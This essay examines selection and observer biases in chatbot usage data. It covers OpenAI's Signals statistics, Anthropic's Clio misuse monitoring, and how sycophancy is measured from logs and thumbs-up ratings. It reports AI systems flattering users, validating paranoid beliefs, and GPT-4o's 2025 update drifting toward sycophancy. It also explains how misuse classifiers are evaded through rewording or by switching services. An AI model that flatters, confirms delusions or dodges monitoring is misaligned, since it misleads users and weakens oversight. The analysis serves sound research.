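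One of the paper's most quoted results is that people rarely use ChatGPT to express themselves, with such use making up 2.4% of messages according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview* (2025). In *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT*, Keegan concluded from the results that people weren't falling in love with chatbots or having deep conversations with them, but "just using it to make their work better and figure things out". Whether the data support that conclusion depends partly on which messages OpenAI counted and how it sorted them.

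### How a message becomes a percentage

For each month covered by Signals, OpenAI samples 100,000 messages. A language model removes names and other identifying details, and the system separates each message from the account that sent it. A classifier then assigns each message a topic from a fixed list, using up to ten earlier messages as context and reading no more than 5,000 characters of each. Researchers work with the labels and do not see the message text.

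This protects users, but it also prevents researchers from spotting disguised questions. If someone asks about their own painkillers but says they are a patient's, researchers see only the label. The contractors Cox described do read some ChatGPT conversations, but they do so to rate the chatbot's replies.

OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, so that outsiders can't work out whether a particular message was in the data. OpenAI published the formula for the noise in the first data dictionary for Signals. Under that formula, the noise is at most a few dozen messages per 100,000, which hardly matters for a category with 2,400.

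Errors by the classifier could matter more. The blog Thoughtful Technologist points out that the 2025 team checked its classifiers on only 149 WildChat conversations, and that the people who labeled the topics by hand agreed only moderately. If 2.4% of those conversations involved self-expression, that would be about four, too few to show how well the classifier recognizes it. WildChat's users also knew that their conversations would be shared, so people with private accounts may hint at a problem in ways the check didn't cover.

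The definition of self-expression is also narrow. It includes greetings, small talk, relationships, personal reflection, games and role-play. Fiction, including erotic stories, counts as writing instead, and requests for tips on reducing stress count as practical guidance. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a separate classifier sorted the same messages by what the user wanted and labeled 49% as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. "Expressing" means any message that requests neither information nor a task, presumably including a plain "thanks", so the 11% doesn't measure how often people confide in ChatGPT, and neither does the 2.4% for self-expression.

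The paper and Signals also sample messages differently. The paper samples conversations and then picks one message from each, while Signals gives every message the same chance of being picked. Suppose one user has a 40-message conversation about a breakup and ten others each ask one question about cooking. With the paper's method, a sampled message has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of coming from the breakup conversation. With the Signals method, the chance is 40 in 50, or 80%. The share of self-expression could therefore differ between the paper and a later Signals figure even if nobody's behavior changed.

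### Which exclusions are documented

An early 2026 version of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* lists four exclusions from Signals: users who opted out of having their chats used for training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and users with deactivated or banned accounts. OpenAI (2026), the report that launched the series, confirms the first two. Keegan describes the 2025 paper's sample as logged-in adults who had not opted out.

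The evidence for the other two rules is weaker because it comes only from the methodology page. That page describes how the sampling for Signals differs from the paper's but mentions no difference in who was left out, so the paper probably followed the same rules. OpenAI has since moved its methodology into a data dictionary, whose first version mentions the age limit but not opt-outs, deletions or bans. The October 2026 update continues the same series, so it presumably follows the earlier rules.

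None of these early 2026 documents gives the number of people or conversations removed, or compares them with those that remained. OpenAI could presumably publish the number of opt-outs, deletions and bans each month without anyone reading a message. Without such figures, readers can safely assume only that the paper's "representative" sample represents the conversations that were eligible for it.

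### Users who opt out of training

OpenAI trains on individual users' chats unless they opt out, and its *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that opting out covers only new conversations. The research rule seems broader. The methodology page describes it as removing users who have opted out, so it may also remove their chats from before the opt-out.

Some people opt out because they fear someone will see what they write, but others have different reasons. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), many ChatGPT users wanted to opt out even though nothing they had shared worried them. One felt that OpenAI shouldn't use the data of someone who paid for the service. Another liked to test the chatbot with "all kinds of wild things" and thought chats from an opted-out period should stay out of the training data because they would "make the AI go insane". At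 the time, users who switched off training in the settings also lost their chat history. They could keep it by filling in a form instead, but OpenAI linked to the form only from a help article. So the people who opted out in 2023 were probably those willing to give up their history or search for the form. OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* says opted-out chats now stay in the user's history, which may have changed who opts out.

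An opt-out removes all of a person's messages, whatever the topic, so it changes the mix of topics only if people who opt out use ChatGPT differently from others. They might be guarded people who reveal little anyway. Or they might write more frankly once they have opted out, in which case Signals would lack some of the most candid conversations on the service. People who handle confidential work also have a reason to opt out, so the rule may remove a larger share of work messages than of personal ones.

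Excluding users who opted out of training probably has little effect on the measured share of self-expression. In the British survey by Malki and colleagues, only 7.1% of chatbot users had opted out. If such users sent 7.1% of ChatGPT's messages, and self-expression were twice as common in their messages as in everyone else's, it would make up about 2.6% of all messages instead of 2.4%.

### Users under 18

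Minors are missing from the data mostly for reasons unrelated to awareness of being observed. OpenAI would exclude a 15-year-old who gave their real age even if they had never thought about who might read their chats. This is ordinary selection bias, and it doesn't weaken claims about adults.

Excluding minors matters when people use the figures to describe everyone on ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages in the 2025 study. Teenagers just below the age limit may also be heavy users, and their messages probably include a lot of homework, role-play and talk about friends. If so, the published shares of tutoring and self-expression are probably lower than they would be with minors included.

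Awareness of being observed can also put teenagers into the sample. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI announced a system to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and said it would try to contact the parents of a minor who was thinking about suicide. A teenager who doesn't want their parents contacted has a reason to claim to be 18. If OpenAI accepts the claim, its researchers count the conversation as an adult's.

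It is less clear whether users who never gave an age are removed. According to the data dictionary, the messages come from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which would exclude these users. But according to the same document, the breakdown by age omits people who didn't report one, which would be unnecessary if they had already been removed. The other statistics may include them, and with them an unknown number of teenagers.

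### Deleted and temporary chats

Deletion is the exclusion most likely to reflect worry about being read and to distort the mix of topics in the sample. Opting out removes all of a user's chats, whereas a user can delete one embarrassing conversation and keep the rest, so sensitive conversations are less likely to remain in the sample. Users may also have reasons for deleting chats other than fear of OpenAI, such as hiding them from a partner or clearing out the sidebar.

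Nobody outside the company knows which topics people delete most, but relationships, sex, health and money are reasonable guesses. If people deleted half of their self-expression messages and 5% of all others, a reported share of 2.4% would correspond to a true share of about 4.5%. Self-expression would still be a small part of ChatGPT use, so the paper's broad conclusion would hold. The error would matter much more to someone estimating how many people bring personal troubles to the chatbot. Users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 2.4% is more than 400 million a week, and in this example an estimate based on that share would miss nearly half of the true number.

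Deletion could also create a false trend, depending on when OpenAI draws the sample. The first Signals release, in February 2026, went back to July 2024. If OpenAI removed deleted chats just before publishing, users had had a year and a half to delete the oldest chats but only a couple of months to delete the newest. If a sensitive topic's true share stayed at 4%, and users had deleted 30% of its oldest messages, 5% of its newest and nothing else, the topic would seem to grow from 2.8% to 3.8%. OpenAI doesn't say on its methodology page when it removes deleted chats.

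The list of exclusions doesn't mention temporary chats, but they are probably missing too, since OpenAI doesn't train on them and normally deletes them after 30 days. Users who choose this mode have decided before typing that the conversation shouldn't be kept, so these chats may be particularly candid. OpenAI may still review them for abuse.

### Closed and banned accounts

A ban removes all of a person's chats from the sample, including the harmless ones. The missing chats presumably include more fraud, threats and forbidden sexual material than the average user's. People are banned for what they wrote, whether or not they knew someone might read it. If anything, users who felt sure that no one was watching would be easier to catch.

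Excluding banned users hardly affects the figures OpenAI publishes in Signals, because its list of topics has no category for misuse. But it would badly distort an estimate of misuse based on the same sample, because the sample includes only people OpenAI had not banned.

"Deactivated" is vaguer and may cover people who closed their own accounts, some after reading an alarming story about privacy. If so, a scandal could remove conversations that users wrote months earlier, when they weren't worried.

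The 2025 sample also left out people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Some may log out so that a question isn't attached to their name, while others don't bother to sign up.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in the New York Times's copyright case against the company. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on chatbot privacy, the order covered all consumer users of ChatGPT and customers of the API, the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models. It applied even to chats that users had deleted. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved.

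During those months, OpenAI kept chats in storage after users deleted them. Signals covers the same months, but its rule excludes deleted conversations even if a copy still exists.

| What the user did | The user's own history | OpenAI's storage | Signals sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opted out of training | Chats stay | Chats stay | User left out |
| Deleted a chat, in normal times | Chat gone | Normally gone within 30 days | Chat left out |
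| Deleted a chat while the order applied | Chat gone | Chat kept | Chat left out |
| Used a temporary chat, in normal times | Never there | Normally gone after 30 days | Probably left out |

People who donate their histories export what is still in their accounts, so donated histories match the column for the user's own history. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could therefore have received chats from donors who had opted out of training, while Signals excludes such users. Neither their collection nor Signals includes deleted chats.

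No published study seems to have measured whether people used ChatGPT differently because of the order. Even the direction of the change in Signals would be hard to predict. Users who had relied on deleting their sensitive questions might have stopped asking them, which would lower the share of sensitive topics. Others might have decided that deleting was pointless and kept their chats, so that more of those chats reached the sample. Users who never heard of the order had no reason to change anything.

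The monthly figures in Signals cover the months before and after the order, so an outsider could look for a jump in May or June 2025. But many students finish their school year around then, and news of the order spread gradually. Daily counts of deletions and temporary chats would be more informative, but OpenAI has not published them.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Until 2025, Anthropic trained its models on consumers' conversations with Claude only if they gave explicit consent. According to *Position*, it switched in September 2025 to training on these conversations unless people opt out, which is also OpenAI's default. Anthropic normally keeps chats for 30 days if people opt out and for up to five years if they don't.

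That difference could bias research on Claude even if Anthropic never deliberately excluded anyone from a study. An analyst who samples last week's conversations would find chats from people who allowed training and from people who opted out. A year later, a sample from the same week would contain mostly chats from people who allowed training, because the others would have expired. If people who opt out are more cautious, or have more to be cautious about, the older data will make Claude's users look more relaxed about privacy than they were. At OpenAI, opting out doesn't shorten storage in this way, and the bias comes from the rule that excludes those users from the sample.

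Anthropic asked existing users to choose whether their chats could be used for training, so within the same few weeks many of them had to think about what happens to their chats. This change is better suited than the court order to studying awareness, because the company knows who saw the request and when. It could compare each person's conversations before and after, but only soon after the choice, while it still had the chats of those who said no. No such comparison seems to have been published.

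## Misuse detection when users know they are monitored

Anthropic also searches conversations with Claude for misuse, partly with a system called Clio. Clio lets staff see what large numbers of people use Claude for without reading their chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

A language model first summarizes what each user wanted in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the closest ones. A model then reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description for the group. For ordinary research on how people use Claude, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model also removes groups whose descriptions still reveal private information.

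When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it keeps small groups of conversations and skips the final privacy check, and a few authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Grouping can expose schemes that wouldn't be visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. A person planning an attack alone wouldn't produce such a pattern, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare cases. Anthropic has separate safety classifiers that flag harmful conversations.

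### How well Clio works

The published results cover only Claude.ai Free and Pro users in October and November 2024. Anthropic also ran Clio on some of its API traffic for safety investigations, but the paper doesn't include those results. It also excludes business accounts, so it can't show how much misuse goes through them.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 ordinary topics in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with about 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which also made the invented conversations worse. People then checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations. They judged the summaries accurate for 93% of the conversations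 chosen at random and 98% of those that safety software had flagged.

These are good results for conversations whose purpose is fairly plain. But the invented users had no reason to hide anything, and software had already caught the real harmful conversations. Neither test measures how Clio handles a request from someone trying not to be noticed.

The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. About 10% contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization. After the conversations were summarized, about 1.5% of the summaries did, and none of the final group descriptions did. A model checked for these details, and it had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. The results should reassure people who worry about appearing in a study of how people use Claude, but they offer little comfort to anyone worried about a false accusation, because a misuse investigation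 has to lead back to an account.

Clio can also reveal mistakes by the safety classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the team compared each group's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.71. Groups with high ratings and few flags pointed to misuse that the classifiers were missing. They had flagged 60% of the conversations in a group asking for a novel with extreme sex and violence, but only 31% in a group doing unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text. (A missed flag doesn't mean that Claude went along with the request, since it may have refused.)

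The comparison depends on Claude's ratings being right. They agreed well with human ratings on the 200 conversations that people had also rated, with a correlation of 0.84. But if a user describes a harmful project in harmless terms, Claude and the classifiers may both miss the harm, and their agreement would then wrongly suggest that the classifiers had worked. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a given behavior is absent, and that people may misrepresent their intentions or split a project across several companies' models.

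*Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* acknowledges that some users may find Clio invasive and trust chatbots less because of it. The paper describes the methods anyway, but withholds the exact number of groups because it could help people work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

### Why a falling count is ambiguous

Companies want some people to hold back from misuse, but when people hold back questions about their health, health researchers lose data and nobody gains. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announced measures to interrupt harmful behavior and direct people to help. If such measures work, the logs should contain less evidence of misuse, but they could also contain less evidence if the measures failed.

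Suppose that in one month, people have 1,000 conversations with a harmful purpose on a chatbot, and its classifier flags half of them. It also flags 500 lawful conversations by mistake, for a total of 1,000. The company then announces that staff review flagged chats and may call the police. The next month, the total is 750. With these invented numbers, any of the following could have happened:

| What users did | Harmful chats here | Harmful chats elsewhere | Harmful chats flagged | Lawful chats flagged | Total flagged |
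|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Half of the harmful users gave up | 500 | 0 | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| Half of the harmful users went to another service | 500 | 500 | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| Harmful users chose less recognizable words | 1,000 | 0 | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| Half of the wrongly flagged lawful users stopped asking | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 250 | 750 |

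The announcement has reduced harm only if harmful users gave up. If lawful users left instead, human reviewers could tell, because the harmful share of flagged chats would rise from half to two-thirds. But if harmful users gave up, moved to another service or changed their wording, the share would fall to one-third in every case. To tell these three cases apart, the company would need information from outside its flagged chats, some of it from outside its own service.

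Malicious users who know they are monitored may move to another service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that malicious users seldom rely on one platform and sometimes use several companies' AI models. When a company bans them, their conversations on its service end, but their project may continue elsewhere.

Product changes can also alter the count. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Someone who would have sent 20 violent messages might be cut off after five. An analyst counting messages would see a large fall, but one counting chats would see a rise if the person started again in a new chat.

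Rising counts are also hard to interpret. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and OpenAI reports sending 126,597 in the first half of 2026. The 69% increase doesn't mean that 69% more people were offending, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image. When the number rose in early 2025, a spokesperson pointed to more capacity to review material, more products that accepted images and a growing number of users.

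Capacity matters for threats of violence too. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. One former member felt as if the job was to read people's diaries. If a team has more cases than it can handle, the number it completes mostly reflects the team's size, and misuse could double or halve without changing that number.

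### What companies have told users about the police

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) was mostly about users in distress. It also said that when the company detected someone planning to harm others, a small team would review the conversations and could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might tell the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

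Some users learned of this only from news coverage. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were "incensed". The German news site heise online asked whether OpenAI scanned everyone's chats, including those of subscribers and people who had opted out of training, but had no answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. Readers could reasonably have assumed that paying or opting out gave them no protection.

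OpenAI later faced the opposite complaint, that it had told the police too little. Months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it had banned an account belonging to the killer without alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologized for this in April 2026. Days later, OpenAI published the policy it still cites. OpenAI now says that it refers imminent threats to the police, whereas in 2025 it said that it "may" do so. A user doesn't have to name a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to act, and reviewers consider patterns across conversations as well as single messages. Users can appeal a ban.

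On October 30, 2026, OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. We therefore can't tell from this number whether threats had become more common or OpenAI had become more willing to report them.

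OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering July to December 2026. But it planned to start ending violent chats within weeks of the October announcement, so a single total for those six months would mix conversations from before and after the change. Monthly figures would be more useful, though Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing even the number of bans or ended chats.

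Anthropic has reported users too. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two referrals to police within six weeks and says that the company had published no threshold for either. Claude users have less information than ChatGPT users about what would get them reported.

It is unclear whether any of this changed what people typed. Coverage of the 2025 statement shows that people were angry, but doesn't show that they used ChatGPT differently. Neither that statement nor the one from April 2026 gives figures on use before and after an announcement. The fall in Wikipedia traffic after the 2013 surveillance disclosures makes some effect plausible, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect on ChatGPT. Many users will never have read the policies, and some of those who did may have found them reassuring.

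### The cost to lawful users

OpenAI acknowledges that people ask about violence because they are frightened or angry, want to understand the news, or want to prevent violence. A woman whose former partner has threatened her might want to know which threats tend to come before an attack. To ask a useful question, she may have to repeat his threats. If she has heard that software scans for violent plans and that staff may call the police, she may decide not to ask.

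A user could reasonably worry about being flagged by mistake. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and programming questions related to security or networking. A security researcher who needs the chatbot for work could lose a lot from a mistaken ban. OpenAI and Anthropic both have people check before they take the most serious steps. OpenAI's reviewers read a flagged chat in context and can dismiss it, and Anthropic doesn't automatically ban users based on how Clio groups their conversations. But a user deciding whether to type a question can't know how well those checks will work.

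It is an open question whether monitoring scares off lawful users or offenders more easily. Lawful users may withdraw first, since many are only mildly curious and can look elsewhere for an answer. But offenders have more to fear from the police, and survey research has found that people with something to hide are the most likely to conceal it. In either case, the lawful group could lose far more conversations in absolute numbers. If 10,000 people ask about poisons for a novel, an exam or a worry about their dog, and 10 ask because they want to poison someone, a 1% drop in the first group removes 100 conversations, while scaring off the entire second group removes 10.

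If lawful users withdrew, those who remained would also look more dangerous. The harmful share of conversations about poisons would rise even if the number of people who wanted to hurt someone stayed the same. A company might respond with stricter monitoring, which could drive away more lawful users.

### Offenders who disclose freely

Some users evidently still reveal harmful plans to chatbots even when they are monitored. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which disclosed a secret program to an American company. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers*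 (2026) adds that OpenAI had banned scammers who posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials.

People accused of planning violence have apparently been just as open. Rijo describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accuse of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so he would have written the messages in the spring of 2026, months after OpenAI announced that it might contact the police. He may not have known that. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies, which makes it harder to judge what he meant. In the United States, Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina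 woman a "personalized plan" for killing her husband. One of the people Anthropic reported had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive.

These cases are good evidence that misuse logs can be useful, because some serious offenders do reveal their plans. Some are careless, some are desperate or delusional, and some need help badly enough to take the risk. One frank conversation can be enough for a company trying to prevent a particular attack.

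We can't tell from the cases what proportion of offenders are frank. Classifiers and reviewers most easily recognize people who say plainly what they want, so a threat report would be full of such people even if most offenders were guarded. The number of cases doesn't help either. If OpenAI's 200 or so referrals all concerned real plots, they could be 80% of the 250 plots that people were working on with ChatGPT's help, or 2% of 10,000, and the files might look the same in both cases.

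## Measuring sycophancy from conversations and user ratings

Misuse analysts mostly judge what users write, but researchers measuring sycophancy also have to judge the chatbot's reply. To do that, they need to know what the user believes or hopes to hear. "Your plan is sound" may be flattery if the plan is bad and the user is attached to it, but it is correct if the plan is good. A classifier therefore has to infer the user's view from the conversation and then determine whether the chatbot deferred to it.

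Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in conversations with Claude. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and removed repeat users, which left about 639,000. One classifier picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

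Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Pressure may well make Claude give way more often, as Anthropic believes, but it also makes sycophancy easier to detect. One sign the classifier looked for was Claude dropping its position when challenged, which can't happen if a user disagrees silently.

Sycophancy is especially hard to judge in quarrels because a usage log almost never includes the other party's version, and a classifier has to infer without it whether the chatbot should have been more skeptical. In a laboratory, researchers can describe the same conflict to a model twice, once from each party's point of view. *ELEPHANT*, a set of sycophancy tests, draws its conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats it as a clear sign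 of sycophancy when a model tells both parties that they are not at fault.

### Hiding whose essay it is

Suppose a student has written an application essay with a weak ending. If she were sure nobody else would read the chat, she would type, "I spent a month on this essay and I'm really proud of it. Is it ready to send?" But she shares the account with her brother, so she types, "A friend asked me to look at this essay. Is it ready to send?"

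The chatbot might tell the student that her essay is ready if she proudly presents it as her own, but that the ending needs work if she says it is a friend's. A classifier would count the first reply as sycophantic and the second as frank. Disguising the essay would therefore get her better advice and remove one case of sycophancy from the log. The log would be accurate about the reply she got, but misleading about how the chatbot treats people who write freely.

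The chatbot might instead praise the essay in both cases. In the second case, a classifier that looks for signs of what the user wants to hear would find none and might label the praise as honest. The researcher would then undercount flattery.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 students ask a chatbot about their own essays, and that it overpraises 30% of essays when users say they are the author and 10% when they credit a friend. If every student claims authorship, the chatbot overpraises 300 essays. If 200 students credit a friend instead, the total falls to 260, or 26%. If the classifier also misses the 20 overpraised essays among those 200, the published figure is 24%.

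No published study seems to have tested this predicted undercount on a usage log, though several experiments support the idea that chatbots defer more to a view when the user claims it. An experiment in *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) changed "I believe" to "they believe" in an expert's opinion. The first-person version produced more sycophancy, according to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026). *SWAY* (2026) cites similar findings by Dubois and colleagues, who also found much more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions. A user who changes "I was right to walk out" to "Is it ever right to walk out?" may therefore remove two cues for sycophancy, the first person and the statement form.

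The closest parallel to the student's essay is the set of 60 disputes in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), such as whether roommates should wash their dishes right after dinner or leave them to soak. The paper labels each position as "my" opinion in some prompts and "their" opinion in others, and compares the model's support for it. The same design could show how much flattery disappears when users hide which side they are on, but it would not show how many users do so.

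Crediting a view to someone else sometimes makes a chatbot more independent, but the chatbot may defer more if a user credits a theory to an invented expert. Seo and colleagues gave 14 open-weight models more than 42,000 factual questions, with and without a suggested answer. A wrong answer credited to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, more than a plain "I think" did. The wording "we think" caused the largest drop, 29 points. Every question had a single correct answer, so the results may not apply to essays and quarrels.

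People who avoid a subject altogether also affect the measured rate of sycophancy, though perhaps not by much. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations Anthropic studied and about a third of the sycophantic ones. In the British survey of chatbot users, about a third were not at all willing to share information about their personal life and relationships. If a third of all relationship conversations were missing from Anthropic's sample, and the missing ones resembled the rest, the true rate would be about 10% instead of 9%. The error would be larger if people mostly held back the quarrels in which they were at fault, since those give a chatbot the most opportunity to flatter.

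### Claude conversations that could mislead users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a broader set of problems that includes sycophancy. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

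The researchers used Clio, which Anthropic also uses to look for misuse, to analyze 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model first discarded conversations that clearly weren't relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model then rated the severity of each problem in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

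The most common severe problem, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. The combined rate of moderate and severe cases across all three problems was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. An analyst whose log had too few personal conversations would therefore underestimate the overall rate.

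The first model kept almost 90% of the moderate and severe cases in a test, so the published rates may be slightly low. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model could rate every severe case as moderate and still meet it.

When Claude distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed, and seldom by making something up. In one group of severe cases, users described plots against them by relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". These users believed that powerful people were watching them, yet they wrote about it at length, often over 30 or more exchanges. So even a strong belief in being watched doesn't always stop people from confiding in a chatbot, though others with the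 same fears may have stayed away.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". The researchers regard these rates as minimums, because many people who regret what they did never return to the conversation to say so. The count could be lower still if users fear that someone will read their chats, since it is embarrassing to admit sending someone a message that a chatbot wrote.

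### Ratings as a selected signal

Claude users can give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three problems, interactions with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher share of thumbs up than rated interactions overall.

By contrast, approval was well below average when users had come to regret acting against their own values or taking on moral judgments that weren't theirs. It was above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still thought the belief was true. A rating can show how satisfied a user is at the time, but a user who has been misled and hasn't noticed may be very satisfied.

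Rated conversations are also an unusual sample because users choose to rate them, and clicking either rating button shares the conversation with Anthropic, according to a footnote in the company's study. Users who know this are agreeing to let Anthropic see what they wrote, and even those who don't are deliberately giving the company feedback. Ratings are therefore more exposed to observer effects than ordinary chats, which people can write without thinking about Anthropic.

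A simple formula shows when this matters. Let u be the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating and d the chance that a dissatisfied one does. Then:

ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down = (satisfied users / dissatisfied users) · (u / d)

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied with a flattering conversation and 500 of 1,000 with an ordinary one. If 2% of satisfied users leave a thumbs up (u) and 4% of dissatisfied users leave a thumbs down (d), the flattering conversations get 12 thumbs up and 16 thumbs down, for 43% approval, and the ordinary ones get 10 and 20, for 33%. Both figures are below the true satisfaction rates of 60% and 50%, but the flattering conversations still correctly rank higher. If embarrassment made everyone in the flattering group half as likely to leave a rating, their approval would stay at 43%.

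Embarrassment distorts the comparison only if it affects satisfied and dissatisfied users differently. For example, a man who is pleased to hear that his wife is to blame might not want to send that conversation to Anthropic. If such users rated half as often and dissatisfied users rated as before, approval in the flattering group would fall to 27%, below the ordinary group. Embarrassment could falsely produce the result that Sharma and colleagues reported only if it mainly kept dissatisfied users from rating. This could happen, since someone who followed bad advice might not want to share the conversation. But the researchers found the same pattern across subjects, which makes it less likely that embarrassment about a few topics explains it.

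Ratings are less reliable for tracking changes over time. Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations for this comparison because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. The share with moderate or severe problems rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the researchers note that users may also have become more comfortable disclosing their vulnerabilities, or that different people may have begun leaving ratings. If users became more open, personal conversations would have become more likely to end up in the log, and the problem would appear to grow even if Claude treated everyone as before.

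Anthropic has also used rated conversations to test whether newer models are less sycophantic. It took conversations about personal guidance that users had shared through the feedback button, selected ones in which older models had been sycophantic, and had the new models continue them. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test is demanding because models tend to stay consistent with earlier parts of a conversation, but it covers only the kinds of relationship trouble that users were willing to share with Anthropic.

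### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Companies also use ratings to train their models, so a bias in the ratings can change how a chatbot behaves. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

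In this stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

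User reactions also gave OpenAI no warning. Before the release, it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage, and it went ahead with the release because of the users' response. Within days it concluded that this decision had been a mistake.

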